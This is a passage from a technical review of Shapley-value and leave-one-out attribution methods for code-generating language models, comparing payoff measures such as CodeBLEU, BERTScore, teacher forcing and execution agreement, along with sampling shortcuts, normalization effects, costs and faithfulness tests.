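Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, ran a tougher test. Programmers graded short Python solutions from five models, and the researchers then swapped better or worse answers into each model's output to create many more synthetic models to compare. CodeBLEU gave a different result from the graders on whether one model was better than the other in 16.5 percent of pairs. ChrF, which only compares runs of characters, did so in 8.5 percent. On a second dataset, of classes for a card game, CodeBLEU's result differed from the graders' in 62.5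 percent of pairs, mostly because its scores showed no significant difference where the grades did. That dataset had only two original models, with similar scores. The study also had too few grades per program to test the measures on individual outputs, which is how an attribution uses them.

More recent benchmarks compare CodeBLEU with the results of running the code. *CONCUR* (2026) gave 23 models 115 multithreaded Java tasks and checked the programs with a tool that explores possible thread orderings. Zephyr 7B had a higher average CodeBLEU than Codestral 22B (0.53 versus 0.47) but solved only 3.5 percent of the tasks, compared with Codestral's 40 percent. *PCEval* (2026) tested code for Arduino circuit boards. On one task, GPT-4.1's working programs had an average CodeBLEU of 0.53 and its failing ones 0.52, possibly because a small mistake such as a wrong pin number stops the circuit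 from working but hardly affects the score.

These benchmarks compare a model's code with a solution written by someone else, though a correct program can look very different from that solution. FeatureSHAP compares two outputs of the same model, so it needs to measure whether behavior has changed, not whether the code is correct. The closest evidence comes from Dristi and Dwyer's *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025). They ran 3,117 pairs of Python programs on generated inputs to measure how similarly the programs in each pair behave. According to *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026), which reviews this work, CodeBLEU correlated strongly with how alike the programs looked. The review also describes experiments by Nikiema and colleagues in which several similarity measures gave high scores to programs with different meanings. Measures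 based on neural embeddings had particular trouble with small edits that change behavior.

Shared code makes this worse. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) discusses models that revise existing programs. Revisions are usually short, so even a wrong one leaves most of the code matching the reference, and in one case the median CodeBLEU was above 80 out of 100. Removing one minor requirement from a prompt may well have a similar effect, which would crowd the payoffs into a narrow range near 1.

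The structural parts of CodeBLEU do, however, tolerate many harmless rewrites. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applied a range of transformations meant to preserve a program's meaning and found that 77 percent kept a syntax score above 0.9 and 89 percent kept a data-flow score above 0.9. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop was among the exceptions. On this evidence, a high CodeBLEU score shows that two programs share much of their text and structure, but developers shouldn't take it as a sign that the programs do the same thing.

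### Comparing two summaries

For summaries, FeatureSHAP uses BERTScore, a measure by Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019). A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. BERTScore matches every token with the most similar token in the other text, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Let $s_{ij}$ be this cosine for token $i$ of the reference, which has $m$ tokens, and token $j$ of the new text, which has $n$. Then

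$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,s_{ij},\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,s_{ij},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, $R$, drops when the new text leaves something out, and precision, $P$, drops when it adds something. Take "total size" as the reference and "combined file size" as the new text, with these invented similarities:

| | combined | file | size |
|---|---|---|---|
| total | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
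| size | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The best matches for the two reference tokens are 0.8 and 0.9, so $R$ is 0.85. The best matches for the three new tokens are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, so $P$ is 0.73, and $F$ is 0.79. A measure that counts identical words would match only "size". Matching similar words could also hide an important change, such as from "largest file" to "smallest file", because the phrases share "file", and "largest" and "smallest" appear in similar contexts.

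Researchers usually test summary measures against people's ratings of the summaries, which the measures don't predict very well. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), conventional measures had correlations below 0.5 with human scores for code summaries, and language models acting as judges barely reached 0.3. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of the field, finds that measures of word overlap often agree only weakly with human preferences. It cites work on commit messages, which are short descriptions of code changes, in which a language-model judge agreed strongly with people and its scores were closer to BERTScore than to word overlap. How useful such judges are evidently varies with the task and the set-up.

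A value function only has to measure how similar two summaries are, which is easier than judging their quality. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) tested metrics on both tasks. The embedding model voyage-code-3 correlated at 0.43 with people's ratings of overall quality but at 0.81 with their ratings of similarity to a reference. METEOR, which matches words and their variants, reached 0.75 on similarity, and its difference from voyage-code-3 was not statistically significant. The embedding methods tested score whole texts instead of matching tokens as BERTScore does, but the result suggests that similarity is a safer value function for summaries than for code.

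### Scoring the original output with teacher forcing

A different kind of payoff skips the new output altogether. Teacher forcing, a term from the training of language models, means feeding the model a fixed text and recording the probability it gives to each next token. For an attribution, the fixed text is the original output $y$, with $\ell$ tokens, and the model gets it together with the reduced input $x_S$. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the log probabilities:

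$$v(S)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\,(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x_S)$$

Scoring the probability of a fixed output avoids the randomness of sampling, because the model generates nothing. It can also detect an influence too weak to change the output. If deleting an instruction lowers a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.6, a model that always picks the most likely token will still write the same code, so a payoff based on the similarity between outputs won't change.

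The forced text can also reveal what the deletion removed. If "use descending order" is deleted from the request for the sorting function, the probability of the token `reverse` might fall from 0.9 to 0.05. But once `reverse` is supplied from the original output, the model will predict `=True` almost as confidently as before. Nearly all of the effect falls on one token, so the average log probability of a 20-token output drops by only 0.14. The payoff also doesn't show what the model would have written instead, so it can't distinguish a harmless alternative from a broken one.

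Teacher forcing needs the probabilities of tokens the user chooses, not just those the model generates. Anyone running an open-weight model can get these, but a service that returns only text doesn't provide them. The SHAP library's documentation covers both cases. With direct access to a model, the library's `TeacherForcing` class computes log odds, another way of expressing probabilities. For a model that returns only text, the user must supply a second "similarity model" to approximate the log odds. The explained model generates a new text from the reduced input, and the similarity model estimates how likely the original output is, given that new text. The result therefore depends partly on the second model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare several such ways of turning text into a number, including BERTScore.

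Open models also let researchers apply these methods to many systems in one study. *Performance and Interpretability Analysis of Code Generation Large Language Models* (Pendyala and Thakur, 2025) examines 15 open-source models, including Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. It uses Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from a random selection of orders, and feature ablation, which removes features without averaging over coalitions. The tasks come from Rosetta Code, which collects solutions to the same problems in many programming languages. Pendyala and Thakur describe their software in *Rosetta-Xai* (2026). It scores individual tokens and covers 17 tasks and all 42 directions of translation among seven languages, with models of 1.3 to 34 billion parameters.

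Pendyala and Thakur report that the models were sensitive to specific parts of the prompt. They also used CodeBLEU, but to grade the generated code. A model could score well and still depend heavily on an odd part of its prompt, so the grades can't be used to confirm the attributions.

### Running the code

The most direct way to find out whether two programs behave alike is to run them. The objection that Vitale and colleagues raise to pass/fail scoring, that all failing programs look the same, is sound for a single verdict against the correct answers. It doesn't apply to a graded comparison with the original program, such as the share of test inputs $X$ on which both return the same result:

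$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[M(S)(x)=M(N)(x)\big]$$

Here $M(S)(x)$ is the result of running the program generated from coalition $S$ on input $x$, and the bracket is 1 if the results are equal and 0 otherwise. The function `count_matches` is a good test case because it has a bug. It converts the ending to lowercase but not the file names, so it misses "a.PDF".

| File names | Ending | Correct | Original | `.lower()` deleted | Variables renamed |
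|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a.txt, b.txt | .txt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a.txt, b.txt | .TXT | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a.txt, b.csv | .CSV | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a.PDF, b.pdf | .PDF | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three programs fail the last test, so all three score 0 under a rule that requires every test to pass. Agreement with the original is 0.5 for the version without `.lower()` and 1.0 for the renamed one. Removing "ignore case" from the full prompt therefore lowers the agreement score by 0.5, and removing the naming instruction leaves it unchanged. A developer who cares about behavior would want this result.

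The share of tests that a program passes is another graded measure. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists a version of it, AvgPassRatio, among the standard ways to evaluate code. In the example it would be 0.75 for the original and 0.25 without `.lower()`. But scoring this way shows which parts of the prompt make the code more correct, which is a different question, and every program that fails all the tests scores 0. Agreement can be computed without correct answers and can still separate two programs that fail every test.

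Comparing programs by running them also has weaknesses. The last row of the table counts as agreement although the original function found "b.pdf" and the altered one found "a.PDF". If the tests had included only lowercase endings, deleting `.lower()` would have appeared to change nothing. The evaluator also has to decide how to handle cases where both programs crash, or where a coalition yields a function with another name or no code at all. Running unknown code requires a secure environment, and many programs write files or call other services instead of returning a value. Execution is demanding enough that *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) investigates whether CodeBLEU, embeddings or language-model judges could approximate its results.

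Agreement also gives no partial credit to a program that is nearly right. Evtikhiev and Sokolov make this point about tests in general, using two failed attempts to remove the empty values from a dictionary. One has a stray bracket but is otherwise nearly right, while the other lists all the values. A developer could easily repair the first, but it doesn't run, so it would get the same 0 as a program with nothing in common with the original. CodeBLEU would probably give them different scores.

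Both payoffs can be computed from the same model outputs, so using both requires no extra model calls. Keeping the two attributions separate is more informative than averaging them. An instruction that scores high on similarity and low on agreement, like the naming instruction above, mostly affects how the code is written. The opposite pattern suggests an instruction such as "ignore case", which adds only a few characters to the program but changes its results.

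## Estimating the values and what the shortcuts change

An exact Shapley calculation needs the payoff of every coalition, and each payoff usually takes a separate run of the model. Three features have eight coalitions, and twelve have 4,096. In an example from Vitale and colleagues, a 200-token input has 2²⁰⁰ coalitions if each token is a feature, far more than any computer could run, but only 256 if the tokens are grouped into eight features.

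These counts assume that the software stores each payoff and reuses it. Naudot and colleagues calculate that the number of calls rises to *n*·2ⁿ if the software reruns the model each time a coalition appears in the formula. For eight features, that is 2,048 calls. Replacing absent text with several alternatives and averaging the results multiplies the count again. The course notes *SHAP Computation* calculate this for numerical data.

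Most tools therefore run only some of the coalitions. The resulting scores may roughly estimate the Shapley values or measure something else, depending on which coalitions the tool runs and how it averages the results.

### Sampling random orders

A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features can be added, so one shortcut is to estimate it by averaging over a random sample of orders. The Captum library's documentation describes shuffling the features, adding them to the baseline one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step, and repeating with a new shuffle.

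Suppose the sample for the sorting request contains only the order T, I, D and its reverse. T contributes 0.5 in the first order and 0.8 in the second, I contributes 0.2 and 0.0, and D contributes 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.65, 0.10 and 0.15, already close to the exact values of 0.633, 0.133 and 0.133. They also sum to 0.9, because the contributions within any order add up to the whole gain from the empty prompt to the full one.

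With eight features, each new order needs at most seven new runs, because every order begins with the empty prompt and ends with the full one. Ten orders need at most 72 runs instead of 256. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

*SHAP Computation* describes the same average in terms of coalitions. Sampling a coalition for feature $i$ means picking a size from 0 to $n-1$, with every size equally likely, and then picking a random coalition of that size from the other features. The average change when $i$ joins these coalitions also approaches the Shapley value as the sample grows. TokenSHAP uses random coalitions too, but it combines them differently.

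### TokenSHAP's algorithm

Horovicz and Goldshmidt call their method a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on random samples. It has six steps:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and store the output.
2. Build the *n* prompts that each lack exactly one feature.
3. Optionally, add random coalitions. A sampling ratio sets the total number of coalitions as a share of 2ⁿ − 1. A ratio of 0 adds none.
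4. Run the model on each of these prompts and measure how similar the output is to the stored one.
5. For each feature, take the average similarity of the coalitions that include it and subtract the average similarity of those that don't.
6. Normalize the scores.

If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of coalitions that the method runs, the fifth step computes

$$s_i=\operatorname*{mean}_{S\in\mathcal{C},\,i\in S} v(S)\;-\operatorname*{mean}_{S\in\mathcal{C},\,i\notin S} v(S)$$

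FeatureSHAP takes over this procedure.

The third step of the published pseudocode contains a mistake. It sets the total number of coalitions to the smaller of *n* and the number given by the sampling ratio. The *n* leave-one-out prompts use up that total, so the pseudocode never adds a random coalition. Since Horovicz and Goldshmidt report experiments with higher ratios, their software presumably uses a different rule.

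The more important difference from the Shapley formula is in the fifth step. The Shapley formula compares each coalition with the same coalition plus one feature, and weights the comparisons by coalition size. TokenSHAP subtracts one average from another, weighting all coalitions within each average equally. The meaning of the result depends on which coalitions are in $\mathcal{C}$.

### Every coalition with equal weight

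Suppose the method runs all 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty and full ones. Half of them include feature $i$. Each of these has a partner that is identical except that $i$ is missing, so the difference between the two averages becomes an average over pairs:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Game theorists call this the Banzhaf value, after John Banzhaf, who used the idea to measure voting power. It shares symmetry, linearity and the null-player property with the Shapley value but lacks efficiency. In the sorting request, it gives 0.625 to T and 0.125 each to I and D. These sum to 0.875, less than the 0.9 that the features jointly add.

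The two values are close here because the weights differ little with only three features. With eight features, each feature can join 128 coalitions of the other seven. The Shapley formula gives each coalition size an eighth of the weight, which is explicit in *TokenShapley*'s version because it averages within each size first. The Banzhaf value gives 55 percent of the weight to coalitions with three or four members and less than 1 percent to the coalition of all seven. It therefore depends mainly on the model's responses to prompts missing about half their text. Such prompts are less like real requests than prompts missing a single instruction.

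Omitting one coalition can matter when there are few features. TokenSHAP's algorithm counts 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions, which suggests that it skips the empty prompt. Dropping the empty prompt's payoff of 0.1 raises the average for coalitions that lack I from 0.425 to 0.533 and lowers the score of I from 0.125 to 0.017. With eight features, the same omission would remove one of the 128 payoffs in that average and hardly change the result.

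### What a sampling ratio of 0 measures

Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to 0 in their experiments to save computation, so FeatureSHAP ran only the prompts that lack a single feature. Let $u_i$ be the payoff when only feature $i$ is absent, and let $\bar u$ be the average of these payoffs. One coalition lacks $i$, and the other $n-1$ include it. The score is then

$$s_i=\frac{n\bar u-u_i}{n-1}-u_i=\frac{n}{n-1}\,(\bar u-u_i)$$

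A lower $u_i$ means a higher score, so the method ranks features in the same order as leave-one-out. The scores sum to zero because differences from an average cancel out. A feature with less influence than average gets a negative score even if removing it changes the output, and a feature with no influence usually gets a negative score instead of zero.

In the sorting request, the payoff is 0.2 without T and 0.8 without I or without D. The average is 0.6 and $n/(n-1)$ is 1.5, so the raw scores are 0.6 for T and −0.3 each for I and D. Removing either I or D lowers the similarity by 0.2, so their negative scores do not mean that they made the output less like the original.

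| Calculation | T | I | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.633 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Equal weights, all coalitions | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Equal weights, empty prompt left out | 0.600 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Sampling ratio of 0 | 0.600 | −0.300 | −0.300 |

Vitale and colleagues report scores that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The raw scores sum to zero, so the software can't simply divide them by their sum and must first change them in some other way. Shifting them so that the lowest becomes zero, or clipping negative scores to zero, gives T 100 percent and the two instructions nothing. Taking absolute values would give T 50 percent and each instruction 25 percent. The exact Shapley values give T about 70 percent and each instruction about 15 percent.

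Neither Vitale and colleagues nor Horovicz and Goldshmidt give a formula for the normalization. Public code derived from TokenSHAP subtracts the lowest score from every score and divides by the gap between the highest and the lowest. The results run from 0 to 1 but don't generally sum to 1, so FeatureSHAP must differ in at least one step. Subtracting the lowest score always gives one feature a score of exactly zero, which matters for tests that use a zero as evidence that a method identifies irrelevant text.

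A longer prompt shows how much depends on this step. The payoffs here are invented:

| Feature removed | Payoff | Drop from 1.0 | Share of all drops | Share after shifting | Share after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.2 | 0.8 | 57% | 70% | 100% |
| Constraint 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 21% | 20% | 0% |
| Constraint 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Constraint 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 7% | 0% | 0% |

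All three shares come from the same four model outputs. A developer who saw the clipped version might think the model had ignored every constraint. In one of Vitale and colleagues' examples, two features account for more than 78 percent of the attribution, and some of that concentration could come from the normalization.

Leave-one-out is itself a reasonable measure. The drop from 1.0 shows how much the output changed when one instruction was missing, which is often what a developer wants to know. In the sorting request, the drops are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, or 67, 17 and 17 percent of their total, close to the Shapley shares. The misleading 100, 0 and 0 comes from subtracting the average and then removing the negative scores. A tool that runs only these prompts could display the drops and label them leave-one-out.

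In the FeatureSHAP paper, Vitale and colleagues excluded prompts with more than 12 features from a test with irrelevant text because, they said, exact Shapley values would take too long to compute. But a sampling ratio of 0 amounts to leave-one-out, which would need only 14 runs for a 13-feature prompt, counting the original, so it's not entirely clear which calculation produced the scores in that test. They also tell tool builders that a low sampling ratio gives competitive results, but they don't compare it with a higher one.

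### Testing the approximation

Horovicz and Goldshmidt computed what they call the true Shapley values, then measured how similar their estimates were to these values at sampling ratios from 0 to 1. They ran the comparison both with the leave-one-out prompts always included and without that guarantee.

With the leave-one-out prompts included, the similarity was fairly stable at ratios of 0 and 0.1. A ratio of 0.2 added a few random coalitions, which could introduce noise without improving accuracy much. For example, a five-token prompt has 31 non-empty coalitions, so a ratio of 0.2 allows six runs, five for the leave-one-out prompts and one for a random coalition. The estimates became clearly better at ratios of 0.4 and above. With eight features, a ratio of 0.4 takes 102 runs, while ten random orders would take 72.

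Horovicz and Goldshmidt don't explain how they computed the true values. If they applied the fifth step of their algorithm to every coalition, the estimates were approaching Banzhaf values, or something close to them, and the test didn't measure how far the estimates were from Shapley values.

Their measure of similarity can also miss large errors in individual scores. They took the cosine of the angle between the vectors of estimated and true scores, where 1 means the same direction. The cosine between the exact scores for the sorting request and the shifted scores of 100, 0 and 0 percent is 0.96, although two of the three features have lost all their credit. A single dominant feature can keep the cosine high even when a method estimates the others badly. For a developer checking whether the model took account of a minor requirement, the error in that requirement's score matters more than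 the cosine.

### Instructions that overlap or depend on each other

Leave-one-out and Shapley values differ most when features interact. Two games with features *a* and *b* show the extremes. In the first, either feature alone is enough to reproduce the original output, as when a prompt states the same requirement twice. In the second, the model reproduces it only when both are present, as when a prompt introduces a list with a heading.

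| Game | Neither | *a* only | *b* only | Both | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the redundant case, leave-one-out gives neither feature any credit, although the output depends entirely on having at least one of them. In the complementary case, it gives each feature credit for the whole effect. Naudot and colleagues use the complementary game to prove that leave-one-out violates efficiency, because the scores sum to 2 while the total gain is 1. Each feature's Shapley value is 0.5 in both games, so Shapley values divide the credit properly but don't distinguish the two kinds of interaction.

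TokenSHAP with a sampling ratio of 0 can't distinguish the games either. The two leave-one-out payoffs are equal in each game, so every raw score is zero.

Code often contains redundant information. In `total_size`, the function's name and the call to `os.path.getsize` both indicate that the function deals with sizes. A model may write much the same summary when either is missing, and leave-one-out would then make both look unimportant. Vitale and colleagues warn that related parts such as docstrings, signatures and implementations can distort Shapley values because the method spreads importance across them. With a sampling ratio of 0, the greater risk is that all of them receive too little importance.

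This affects one proposed use of FeatureSHAP, shortening prompts by deleting parts with low scores. If a prompt asks for descending order in two places, both sentences may have a leave-one-out score of zero, but deleting both would remove the requirement. A developer should delete one sentence, generate the code again and recompute the scores before deleting another.

Complementary features can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a prompt has a heading H, a list L that makes sense only with its heading, and a separate requirement R. H and L add 0.6 to the payoff together but nothing alone, and R always adds 0.4.

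| Feature | Shapley value | Leave-one-out drop | Share with a ratio of 0, after shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% |
| L | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% |
| R | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0% |

R has the highest Shapley value but the smallest leave-one-out drop, so shifting removes all its credit. If the heading and the list are treated as one feature, Shapley values and leave-one-out both give 0.6 to the pair and 0.4 to R. Shifting would still turn these into 100 and 0 percent, as it does for any two features with unequal scores.

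### Shortcuts between leave-one-out and all coalitions

Naudot and colleagues propose a sliding window as a compromise. The method computes Shapley values for the few neighboring features inside the window while keeping all the others in the prompt. It then moves the window by one feature and repeats the calculation. A feature's final score is the average over all the windows that contain it. A window of one feature gives leave-one-out, and a window as long as the prompt gives the ordinary Shapley value.

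Ten features and a window of three give eight windows with eight coalitions each, or 64 calls instead of 1,024. Neighboring windows share many coalitions, so storing the outputs reduces the number of calls to 36.

The window captures redundancy only between neighbors. If a prompt mentions descending order in two adjacent sentences, some windows include both, and each sentence gets credit in the coalitions that lack the other. If one sentence is at the beginning and the other at the end, one is always present while the method tests the other, and both score zero. A developer might well repeat a requirement at the end of a long prompt for emphasis, and a short window would then give neither statement credit.

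*TokenShapley* also saves time, by replacing the language model with a simpler one. To explain a word in an answer, it searches the source text for passages similar to the words before that word, and the tokens that follow those passages vote on the next word. The payoff is 1 if the vote matches the word the language model produced and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for this kind of vote in time that grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of exponentially. The values are exact for the vote, but whether they also describe the language model depends on how well the vote imitates it.

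### When the same prompt gives different outputs

Random output adds another source of error, even if a method runs every coalition. Naudot and colleagues work out which axioms each method satisfies in this situation:

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new output each time | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley, stored outputs | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window | no | no | yes |
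| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

In a game with two features, efficiency can fail if payoffs are not stored. The payoff of *a* alone enters *a*'s score with a weight of ½ and *b*'s score with a weight of −½, and these terms cancel only if both scores use the same value. If the model's output scores 0.6 on one run and 0.5 on the next, the total is off by 0.05. The sliding window fails symmetry because two features with identical effects can have different neighbors.

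The "yes" entries are weaker guarantees than they appear. Naudot and colleagues stress that the symmetry and null-player axioms constrain the scores only when the measured payoffs meet the axioms' conditions. Even if a stray sentence has no effect on the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, the outputs with and without it will often differ by chance, and so will their payoffs. The sentence then doesn't meet the null-player condition and can get a nonzero score.

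Storing one output per coalition restores efficiency, so the scores add up, but it hides the randomness in the model's output. The scores stay the same each time the developer views them, which may make the model seem more predictable than it is. Generating new outputs could produce a different attribution.

Running each coalition several times and averaging the payoffs gives a better estimate of the model's typical behavior. Naudot and colleagues note that this reduces the noise but doesn't restore efficiency if the model draws fresh samples each time a coalition appears in the formula. Storing each coalition's average and reusing it would reduce the noise and restore efficiency, but it would take several times as many model runs. The developer could also use the spread of the individual payoffs to judge how far to trust the scores.

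Leave-one-out is more exposed to chance because each feature's drop depends on one new output, while an exact Shapley value averages over many. With eight features, the Shapley value has about a quarter of the random error of a leave-one-out drop if the original output is fixed and every other payoff varies independently by the same amount. The extra runs therefore make the estimates somewhat more stable, as well as providing information about interactions.

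Naudot and colleagues compared the methods on prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked GPT-4.1-mini for the likely disease. They used Shapley values computed without stored outputs as the reference and again measured agreement by cosine similarity. The version with stored outputs agreed most consistently as the number of symptoms changed. Leave-one-out fluctuated noticeably, and a window of three fell in between. The reference was itself random. The differences between methods could be larger for code, because removing a line often breaks a function, whereas a sentence listing symptoms still reads normally with one removed.

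Vitale and colleagues avoided much of the randomness by having the models always choose the most likely next token, which they consider only a partial solution. Their attributions therefore explain the output under that setting, which may differ from what a developer gets from a tool that chooses tokens more randomly.

### Time and money

Vitale and colleagues measured the cost of FeatureSHAP and TokenSHAP on 400 code-generation prompts and 400 functions to summarize. They timed the whole process, including the division into features. With GPT-4.1-nano, the averages were roughly as follows:

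| | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Time, code generation | 15 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Cost, code generation | $0.002 | $0.015 |
| Cost, code summarization | under $0.0002 | $0.005 |

Results were similar with the largest open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where explaining generated code took about 14 seconds with FeatureSHAP and 58 with TokenSHAP. Across the four models, explaining summaries took 1.5 to 3.4 seconds with FeatureSHAP and 9 to 28 with TokenSHAP.

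FeatureSHAP's savings come from having fewer features. For code generation, it ran about 7 coalitions per prompt, while TokenSHAP ran about 142. For summaries, they averaged about 5 and more than 120. But explaining generated code with GPT-4.1-nano was only about 3.4 times faster with FeatureSHAP, despite 20 times fewer coalitions. This is probably partly because FeatureSHAP first uses GPT-4.1-mini to divide the prompt, and because CodeBLEU takes longer to compute than comparing vocabulary. Dividing the input for summaries needs no language model, which helps explain why the savings in money are larger there.

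These figures are for leave-one-out, or something very close to it. Exact Shapley values for seven features would need 128 runs, slightly fewer than TokenSHAP used. At TokenSHAP's average time and price per run, they would take about 46 seconds and cost about 1.4 cents. This rough estimate leaves out dividing the prompt and the extra time for CodeBLEU, but it suggests that exact values are practical for a typical prompt in this study. At the same rate, twelve features would take about 25 minutes and cost 43 cents, with the runs done one after another. The number of runs doubles with each added feature, so a tool could compute exact values for short prompts and switch to random orders for longer ones.

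A developer who has a specific doubt about an output may accept a 15-second wait. Vitale and colleagues also imagine explanations that are always available while a developer writes a prompt. For code generation, that would mean waiting again after every revision, or running the calculation in the background for outputs the developer may never question.

### Long contexts, reasoning models and agents

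The measurements of computation are for single functions. A request that includes several source files may have hundreds of features, and every leave-one-out prompt contains nearly all of the text. For a context of 100,000 tokens divided into 500 features, leave-one-out requires the model to process about 50 million input tokens, 500 times as many as the original request. Some systems can reuse their work on the part of a prompt before the deletion, which would roughly halve the processing on average.

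Starting with larger features saves more runs. If the 500 features belong to 20 files of equal size, a tool could remove one file at a time and then examine the 25 features of the most influential file, using 45 runs in total. The tool would miss an important line in any file that looked unimportant as a whole, and leave-one-out would underrate files that repeat each other's information.

Each coalition takes more computation with a reasoning model because, as Naudot and colleagues point out, every run includes the intermediate steps the model generates before it answers. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token function, an exact attribution with seven features produces about 650,000 tokens. The reasoning may also take a different path after a small change to the prompt, which adds noise to the payoffs. Naudot and colleagues suggest using the reasoning steps as features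 to find out which ones the answer depends on. This requires access to the reasoning and a way to make the model continue from an edited version of it.

Explaining a coding agent's output takes even more time and money, because the agent may read files, edit them and run tests many times in one task. Measuring an instruction's effect on the final result requires repeating the whole task without that instruction, in a fresh copy of the project. If one task takes 20 minutes and costs $1, leave-one-out with seven instructions takes more than two hours and costs $7. Exact Shapley values take nearly 43 hours and cost $128. One early difference, such as opening another file first, can also change everything that follows, so a fair comparison would need several runs per coalition.

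Explaining one action at a time takes less computation. The tool takes the agent's history up to that action, removes parts of it, and checks whether the agent would still take the same action. Each coalition then needs only one model call, though often with a long context. The attention-based method in *Tokengeist* avoids most repeated runs, but its scores aren't Shapley values.

Explaining single actions makes redundancy harder to avoid. Suppose a user tells an agent not to modify the tests, and the agent repeats this rule in its plan. When the explanation tool deletes the user's instruction from the history, the plan still contains the rule, so the agent's next action stays the same and the instruction gets a leave-one-out score of zero. Shapley values would divide the credit between the instruction and the plan, although the plan contains the rule only because the user asked for it. Finding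 the instruction's full effect would require removing it at the start and letting the agent write a new plan.

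## Testing whether the scores reflect the model's real dependence

More runs bring an estimate closer to the exact Shapley values, but they don't show whether those values describe how the model uses its input. A developer can test that by changing the input in a way the calculation didn't use and checking whether the output changes as much as the scores imply.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* turns this idea into two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the predicted change to match the observed one within a tolerance $\xi$:

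$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\xi$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change measured by running the model on the altered input, and $\hat\Delta$ is the change predicted from the scores alone. The second condition, validity, requires that the model's training included this kind of alteration. The paper measures changes in a token's logit, the number a model converts to a probability. For FeatureSHAP, the natural equivalent is the drop in similarity to the original output.

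The deletions used to calculate the scores are a poor test of them. Leave-one-out perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature because its scores are those measured drops, but it does worse on deletions it hasn't used. For the sorting request, its drops of 0.8 for the task and 0.2 for each instruction imply a loss of 1.2 when everything is removed, but the actual loss is 0.9. Exact Shapley values match the total loss but are off by up to 0.167 on the other deletions, even though calculating them uses every deletion.

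A better test uses new edits. As an invented example, suppose that replacing each feature of the sorting request with neutral filler lowers the payoff by 0.7 for the task, 0.2 for "ignore case" and 0.1 for "descending order". The last row of the table shows the attribution from shifting or clipping leave-one-out scores, multiplied by the total gain of 0.9.

| Attribution | Predicted drops (T, I, D) | Average error |
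|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.63, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Leave-one-out drops | 0.80, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 100, 0 and 0 percent | 0.90, 0, 0 | 0.17 |

All three attributions put the task first and tie the two instructions, so a test that looked only at rankings could not separate them.

Validity is harder to achieve with an ordinary coding model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* rejects SHAP because, if the text that stands for an absent feature is unlike anything in training, the measured effect reflects the model's response to unfamiliar input. The paper's model, Steerling-8B, was trained to reconstruct text with masked tokens, so masked input resembles its training data. Users of a finished model can't retrain it, but they can test it with edits that a programmer might have written.

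### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and perturbation curves

Most published tests delete features and look only at the ranking. Two common measures come from DeYoung and colleagues (2020). Let $R_k$ be the $k$ features with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{comp}(k)=v(N)-v(N\setminus R_k),\qquad \text{suff}(k)=v(N)-v(R_k)$$

A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness, which is the loss from deleting the top $k$ features, and low sufficiency, which is the loss from keeping only those features. For the sorting request with $k=1$, ranking the task first gives a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency of 0.4. Ranking "ignore case" first gives 0.2 and 0.8, which is worse on both measures.

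When features interact, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can contradict each other. If a prompt states its only requirement twice, the model's output stays the same whether the top-scored sentence is deleted or kept alone, so the attribution fails on comprehensiveness and passes on sufficiency. If two features work only together, the attribution passes on comprehensiveness and fails on sufficiency. A study that reports only one measure could therefore make the same scores look faithful or unfaithful, depending on which measure it reports.

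A perturbation curve plots comprehensiveness as $k$ grows, and the area under it summarizes the ranking. For the sorting request, a ranking that puts the task first gives a curve through 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, averaging 0.83, while one that puts it last gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, averaging 0.5. Every ranking reaches the same final point, so only the earlier points can distinguish them.

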